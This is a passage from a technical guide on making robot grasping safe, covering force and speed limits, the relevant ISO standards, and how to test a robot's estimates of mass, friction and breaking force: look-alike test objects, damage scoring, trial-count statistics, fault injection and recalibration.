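No single cap suits both tofu and milk. An engineer could set a different cap for each kind of object, but the robot would then depend on recognising the object and on an estimate of its strength. A fixed cap avoids this dependence if the robot handles only objects that can withstand the capped force, and supports heavier ones from below.

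#### Compliant control

A compliant arm gives way when it meets something unexpected. One common method, impedance control, makes the arm behave like a spring attached to its target position. If the spring has a stiffness of 200 N/m and a shelf is 1 cm closer than the robot expected, the hand presses on the shelf with about 2 N. At a stiffness of 5,000 N/m, the force would be about 50 N. These figures are for steady contact, and a fast-moving hand can exert more force on impact.

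Compliance makes the arm more sensitive to errors in the estimated weight. The controller normally adds an upward force to support the load. If the load is 0.5 kg heavier than the value in the controller, an arm with a stiffness of 200 N/m sags by about 2.5 cm. If the robot drops a 0.5 kg object but the controller keeps applying the force that supported it, the arm rises by the same distance. A compliant arm also doesn't stop the fingers from crushing a cup, unless the gripper is compliant too.

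#### Limits near people

Slowing the arm reduces the energy of a collision. An arm with an effective mass of 5 kg carries 2.5 joules at 1 m/s and about 0.6 joules at 0.5 m/s. A 2 kg load raises the energy at 1 m/s to 3.5 joules. A speed limit based on an estimated load could be too high if the estimate is too low, so an engineer should calculate the limit for the heaviest load the robot is allowed to carry.

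The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, and both parts have new editions from February 2025. Part 1 treats the robot as an incomplete machine (ISO, 2025), and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper and the workplace. ISO's contents list for Part 2 includes contact between moving parts and operators, monitoring of speed limits, payload settings and loss of power. Power loss matters for handling because a gripper that opens when the power fails will drop its load.

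ISO/TS 15066 is a technical specification for collaborative robots, which are industrial robots that share a workspace with people. ISO confirmed it in 2022 and still lists it as current (ISO, 2016), but marked it for revision in June 2025. An engineer starting a project should therefore check for a replacement, and also use the sections on collaborative applications in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2.

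Neither ISO 10218-2 nor ISO/TS 15066 covers household robots. ISO 10218-2 excludes consumer products, service robots in places open to the public, and robots used in healthcare (ISO, 2025). ISO/TS 15066 does not apply to non-industrial robots, although its principles can be useful for them. Even in a factory, ISO 10218-2 does not cover hazards from the nature of the load, such as molten metal or acid. An arm that moves slowly enough to make a collision safe can still spill acid on someone if its gripper lets go, so the engineer has to assess that risk separately.

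## Testing whether the system is safe enough

Fixed limits on force and speed keep some wrong estimates from causing harm, but a team has to test the whole robot on real objects to find out how often it drops or damages things. The tests that risk the least damage should come first. For example, a team can check the robot's mass estimates for hundreds of cartons before it lifts any of them, and fix the problems it finds before testing with cups that could break.

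### Choosing the test objects

A robot that estimates objects' physical properties from their appearance will pass any test in which appearance reliably predicts those properties. The test set therefore needs pairs of objects that look alike but differ in a physical property.

| Pair | Property that differs | How to prepare it |
|---|---|---|
| Full and empty milk cartons | Mass | Fill some with water, reseal them all and weigh each one |
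| Real and plastic apples | Mass, stiffness and bruising | Match the size and colour |
| Dry and wet drinking glasses | Friction | Spray some with a measured amount of water, then find the angle at which each slides |
| Sound and cracked cups | Breaking force | Crack some where the camera cannot see it |

Each pair should count as one result. A robot that assumes every carton is full will be right about half the cartons, but it will get every pair wrong.

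A robot may be unable to detect a hidden crack in a cup. In that case, testing shows what happens when the cup breaks, such as whether the pieces fall on a tray or near a person.

Several recent benchmarks hide a property in this way, as PhyDEX did with its three printed cubes. *ForceBench* (2026) includes identical-looking parcels that differ in mass, and others that weigh the same but have different centres of mass. In *OpenViTac* (2026), a robot must pick out an empty can from similar-looking full ones. In *IMBench* (2026), it must put three identical-looking cubes of 50, 100 and 200 g in order of weight. Guessing would give the right order one time in six, so a tester should compare the robot's score with that figure instead of zero.

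*RoboTwin-Phys* (2026) reports that many other benchmarks vary the appearance and layout of a scene but typically keep physical properties fixed. Park and colleagues chose objects, such as eggs, whose appearance gives a clue to how firmly to grip them. These objects suit a test of whether policies use visual information, but a robot could do well on that test and still be unable to tell a full carton from an empty one.

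The order of the objects also matters. *ForceHarness* (2026) introduces HiddenPhys, a simulated benchmark in which a cube weighs either 0.15 or 0.60 kg. The instruction gives the range but not the value, and a random seed sets the value so that every method is tested on the same sequence. A laboratory can use the same shuffled list of objects for every method. One person sets out the objects, and another who has not seen the list scores the results.

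The team should also hold out whole kinds of object, such as everything ceramic, from both training and calibration. A system that scores better on familiar objects can do worse on others. When Liu and colleagues trained a version of their network from scratch, it identified the mass class correctly 99.8% of the time on familiar objects but 44.5% of the time on look-alikes. The version that did best on look-alikes scored 78.0% on them and 91.0% on familiar objects. Their human-grasp tests on new objects used only familiar kinds, so they do not show how well the network would do on a new kind.

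### Measuring the estimates

For each property, the tester should record the log error and whether the estimate was too high or too low. An average alone can hide the errors that cause accidents.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 50 too low and 50 too high, by a factor of 1.35 | 45 too low and 45 too high, by a factor of 1.1 |
| Large errors | None | 10 too low, by a factor of 5 |
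| Average log error | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Median log error | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Cartons dropped with a grip 1.75 times the calculated minimum | 0 | 10 |

Robot B has the better average and median, but it drops one carton in ten. A test report should therefore include the largest errors and the share of estimates that are wrong in the dangerous direction by more than the robot's margin. For mass, the dangerous direction is an underestimate with a kitchen knife and an overestimate with an empty paper cup.

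The tester should also count how often the true value falls outside the robot's bound (a miss), separately for each group that matters, such as wet or glass objects. A small group gives only a rough estimate of this rate. In a test of 20 wet glasses, a correct 95% bound will still produce three or more misses about 8% of the time, and four or more less than 2% of the time. Four misses are therefore a good reason to stop and recalibrate.

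Testing the robot's lower bound on a cup's breaking force means breaking the cup, so the team can leave this test until the cups are no longer needed. The team can then load each cup until it breaks and compare the force that broke it with the robot's bound. Earlier grasps may have weakened these cups, so the team should also break some that the robot never touched.

### Measuring what the robot does

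Tests should report both damage and success, because a robot that refuses every object, or grips too weakly to lift any, never damages one. *Sensorless strain-bounded grasping of fruit* describes tests on real tomatoes that illustrate this. The robot stopped closing its gripper at either a chosen compression limit or a fixed force, then tried to carry the tomato to a box.

| Setting | Cherry tomatoes carried | Cherry tomatoes marked | Medium tomatoes carried | Medium tomatoes marked |
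|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% compression limit | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 12% compression limit | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Fixed 10 N | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Judged by marks alone, the 3% limit is perfect for medium tomatoes, but the robot failed to carry any of them.

A tester can record one of four outcomes for every object offered to the robot: safe success, success with damage, harmful failure or safe refusal. Suppose one robot accepts only 20 of 100 cups and handles them all safely, while another handles 95 safely, damages three and refuses two. Reporting damage only for accepted cups would give the first robot a rate of 0% and the second about 3%, and would hide the first robot's 80 refusals. The second robot is more useful for yoghurt pots, but its damage rate may be too high for antique glass.

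Park and colleagues similarly combine completion and damage in a safe success rate, the share of attempts that complete the task without damaging the object. After they retrained their policy, this rate rose from 13.9% to 25.0%, even though the policy completed the task far less often.

A policy could score higher for avoiding damage just by gripping everything more weakly. To check this, Park and colleagues tested both versions of the policy on a slippery simulated ice cube with a friction coefficient of 0.12, which needs a firm grip. The original succeeded in 50.0% of attempts and the retrained version in 58.3%, and both closed the gripper almost completely, so the retraining had not weakened every grip. A test set for gentle handling should always include a few heavy or slippery objects to reveal a grip that is too weak.

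A reader also needs to know which attempts the averages leave out. *Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects with Stress-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures the stress in a block of tofu but excludes failed attempts, so the stress would not count if the robot crushed the tofu too badly to lift it. The main simulated results in *Sensorless strain-bounded grasping of fruit* cover only objects within the method's operating range. The robot carried 84% of the objects softer than that range allows and damaged all of them.

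A results table should have separate columns for slips, excess force and time. A slip that the robot catches, or a grip well above the minimum force needed, does no harm to a sturdy object, but either can be an early warning of damage to a fragile one. Time matters because a robot can often reduce damage by moving too slowly to be useful. In the tomato tests at the 12% limit, the gripper took a median of 30 seconds to close.

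### Deciding what counts as damage, and when to look

Two people can score the same crisp differently unless someone first writes down what counts as broken. *Learning Force-Regulated Robotic Manipulation with a Low-Cost Tactile-Force-Controlled Gripper* (2026) counts a crisp as broken only when visible fragments come off, so powder from the edges does not count. Tofu counts as damaged if it cracks or if the gripper compresses it by 18% or more. The paper's force range for tofu is 2.0 to 5.0 N, above the 0.5 to 1.3 N that Han measured. The two studies used different tofu blocks, grippers and definitions of damage, so a tester has to measure the range again for the objects and gripper in the test.

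The person scoring damage should not know which method the robot used. In the tomato tests, an operator scored both contact patches from 0 to 3 without knowing the setting. One tomato looked unchanged but felt soft, and the operator counted it as marked. However, the operator scored the tomatoes as soon as the robot released them, and some bruises take days to appear.

An inspection right after a grasp can miss bruises that appear later. In *ANGEL* (Patel, Vazquez Pantoja and colleagues, 2025), a soft gripper that works like a drawstring bag pulled 56 tomatoes from the vine. None had visible damage at harvest, but five days later two of the 23 medium tomatoes and three of the 33 small ones had bruises. The bruises were 2 to 4 mm long and did not lead to mould or rot. *ANGEL* does not report a hand-picked comparison group, so some of the bruises may have had other causes. A tester can check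 for this by storing untouched fruit from the same batch alongside the grasped fruit.

Some hidden damage is detectable immediately after a grasp. Fast separation, the lighting method Beveridge and Nayar used on their apple, distinguishes light reflected at the surface from light scattered inside the fruit.

1. A projector casts a fine pattern of light and dark squares on the apple, then shifts it so that every point is lit in some photographs and dark in others.
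2. A lit point sends back its surface reflection plus about half of the scattered light, because half of the surrounding skin is lit.
3. A dark point sends back only that half of the scattered light.
4. Subtracting the dark reading from the lit one gives the surface reflection, and doubling the dark reading gives the scattered light.

If a point's brightness is 0.8 when lit and 0.2 when dark, the surface reflection is 0.6 and the scattered light is 0.4. Crushed tissue holds water unevenly, so a bruise appears as an irregular patch in the scattered light. The constant 3 N grip and the grip based on class averages both left such patches, but the grip based on estimated properties did not.

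Beveridge and Nayar found a bruise on a banana a day after testing the class-average grip on it. The grip based on estimated properties left no visible damage in that test. These images are a qualitative check on a few pieces of fruit, and Beveridge and Nayar do not report a damage rate for their 87 grasps of real produce.

Other objects need different delayed checks. A tester can leave dyed water in a cup overnight to reveal any fine cracks, or reweigh a sealed carton the next day to detect a slow leak.

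### What a number of trials can prove

If a robot damages a share *p* of objects, it has a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of getting through *n* independent trials without damaging any. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest damage rate that a clean record does not exclude at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

| Independent trials without damage | Highest damage rate not excluded |
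|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 87 | 3.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), practical constraints often limit tests of robot manipulation to between 10 and 60 trials. Even 60 trials without damage do not rule out a damage rate of 4.9%. Even a 1% rate may be too high, since a robot that picked up 50 glasses a day would break one every two days on average.

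The formula applies only to the kind of damage the tester looked for. Patel and colleagues saw no damage on 56 tomatoes at harvest, which excluded rates of immediate visible damage above 5.2%, but five days later 8.9% of the tomatoes had bruises.

Repeated trials on one object count for less, because an object that survives one grasp will probably survive the next. If each object has *m* grasps and the outcomes on the same object have a correlation of ρ, the total number of grasps *N* is worth roughly

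*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent trials. Beveridge and Nayar's 87 grasps were three on each of 29 items. If a robot did the same without damage, and ρ were 0.5, the grasps would be worth about 44 trials and the highest rate not excluded would be about 6.7%. If ρ were 1, they would be worth 29 trials, and the rate would be 9.8%. A clean record contains no damage from which to estimate ρ, so the cautious choice is to count objects instead of grasps.

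*Physical AI* lists shared set-ups, shared operators and continuous operation as other possible causes of dependence between trials. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a robot does a series of factory jobs without a reset, so one job can affect the next. The paper recommends treating each whole run as a single observation, or allowing for the dependence between jobs.

Every success rate should be reported with the number of trials, because the same percentages are stronger evidence when they come from more trials. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17. If every success rate was equally likely before the test, the first policy has roughly a 90% chance of being better. With ten times as many attempts and the same percentages, that chance would exceed 99.9%. *Learning Dexterous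 Manipulation* (2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 stated the number of real trials behind their main result. Even fewer gave the number of unfamiliar objects.

Comparing two versions of a robot can take more trials than a team expects. *Physical AI* calculates that each version needs about 356 independent trials for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70%, at the usual 5% significance level. A sequential test, which checks the results as they arrive and stops when they are clear, can reduce the number of trials by up to 32%.

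If the robot damages something in one of 300 trials, the highest damage rate consistent with the results is about 1.6%, up from 1.0% with no failures. If the team then changes the robot to fix the fault, the count should start again because the earlier trials tested a different system.

### Feeding the robot false estimates

A robot may complete a thousand lifts without ever using the protections that matter when an estimate is badly wrong. A tester can check those protections directly by changing an estimate in the software without changing the real object, then recording which part of the system stops the error.

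| False input | What should stop it | Sign that it got through |
|---|---|---|
| Half the true mass, with a narrow uncertainty | A comparison with the load on the wrist after a 2 mm lift | The robot carries on with the original mass |
| Twice the true friction coefficient | Slip detection close to the table | The object falls from a height |
| Ten times the true breaking force | The fixed force cap | The measured force exceeds the cap |
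| A mass in grams labelled as kilograms | A check against the heaviest object allowed | The robot grips with its maximum force |
| The previous object's estimate | A check of the object's identity and the time of measurement | The robot uses the old value |
| An estimate with no uncertainty | Wide default bounds | The robot treats the estimate as exact |

Suppose the thin cup from the earlier example weighs 0.356 kg, but the tester gives the robot a weight of 0.20 kg, with the small uncertainty of a good scale. The robot chooses a grip of 3.2 N per finger, although the cup needs about 3.5 N. At a friction coefficient of 0.5, the wrist sensor should register about 3.2 N before the cup slips, far more than the expected 1.96 N. The robot should detect the conflict and put the cup down.

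If slip detection saves the cup instead, the test has still found a fault in the wrist check. The tester should then repeat the test with slip detection switched off, because it can hide failures in other protections. Using a steel cup of the same size and weight avoids damaging the real one, and the tester can compare the measured force with the 6 N at which the real cup would buckle.

The narrow uncertainty is an important part of the test, and one that the Phys2Real experiment with false estimates left out.

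*Sensorless strain-bounded grasping of fruit* shows why systems need to be tested with false inputs on the most delicate objects. Its controller starts with an assumed stiffness for the softest fruit, then replaces it if a measured value is higher. In simulation, the team made the assumed stiffness 1.5 times too high. Damage stayed below 1% for firmer objects, because the controller soon measured their real stiffness, but rose to 91% for the softest. The overall damage rate of 12% obscures this failure on the softest objects.

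The same thing happened when the team made the conversion from motor effort to force wrong by a factor of 1.5. The error cancelled out for firmer objects because it affected both the measured stiffness and the measured force, but for the softest, the controller compared the wrong force with a fixed stiffness, so the error did not cancel.

### Keeping the calibration current

A test result applies to the robot, software and objects tested, and all three change in use. In the simulations of fruit grasping, a downward drift of 0.2 milliamps per second in the motor-current reading raised damage from almost nothing to 16%. An equal upward drift reduced the share of objects carried from 92% to 43%. A short daily test on a reference block of known weight and stiffness can reveal this kind of fault before the robot handles anything fragile.

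The robot should log each estimate and bound, the force it used, the outcome, and the versions of its software and hardware. It can check its mass bound every time it lifts an object, but it learns about friction mainly from slips and about breaking force mainly from damage. Coverage measured on lifted objects leaves out the objects the robot refused to lift, so a person should weigh a random sample of those.

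For a 95% bound, a team could check objects in batches of 100 and investigate if ten or more true values in a batch fall outside the bound. With correct calibration and independent errors, this would raise a false alarm in about one batch in 35. If coverage had fallen to 85%, each batch would have about a 94% chance of revealing it. The team should also check important groups separately, since a supermarket may handle only a few wet bottles among thousands of dry packets, too few for their errors to show up in the overall count.

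The team should recalibrate after changes such as new or worn fingertips, a replaced sensor, a different VLM or new packaging from a supplier, even if no alarm has gone off. *Physical AI* adds that changing how often the controller runs, or how many past observations it uses, alters the system under test. After such an update, the team should repeat at least the tests on look-alikes and false estimates.

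### A reviewer's checklist

| What to check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Test objects include look-alikes with different properties | A robot that always gives the typical value for the class would pass |
| The team held out whole kinds of object | Every kind in the test also appears in training or calibration |
| Error figures include direction and the largest errors | The report gives only an average |
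| Coverage is separate for each important group | Wet or glass objects appear only in the overall figure |
| Every object offered has an outcome | Refusals, failures or difficult objects are missing from the total |
| The test includes heavy and slippery objects | The robot avoids damage by gripping everything weakly |
| Someone wrote the damage rule before the test, and the scorer did not know the method | The definition of damage changed after the results came in |
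| Inspections continue for as long as damage can take to appear | The tester looked only once, right after the grasp |
| The trial count supports the claimed damage rate | The claim is "no damage", with no upper limit, or it counts repeated grasps as new objects |
| The team fed in false estimates and tested each protection separately | Nobody can name the part that stopped each error |
| Someone checks coverage in use and recalibrates after changes | The fingertips, software or stock are newer than the calibration |
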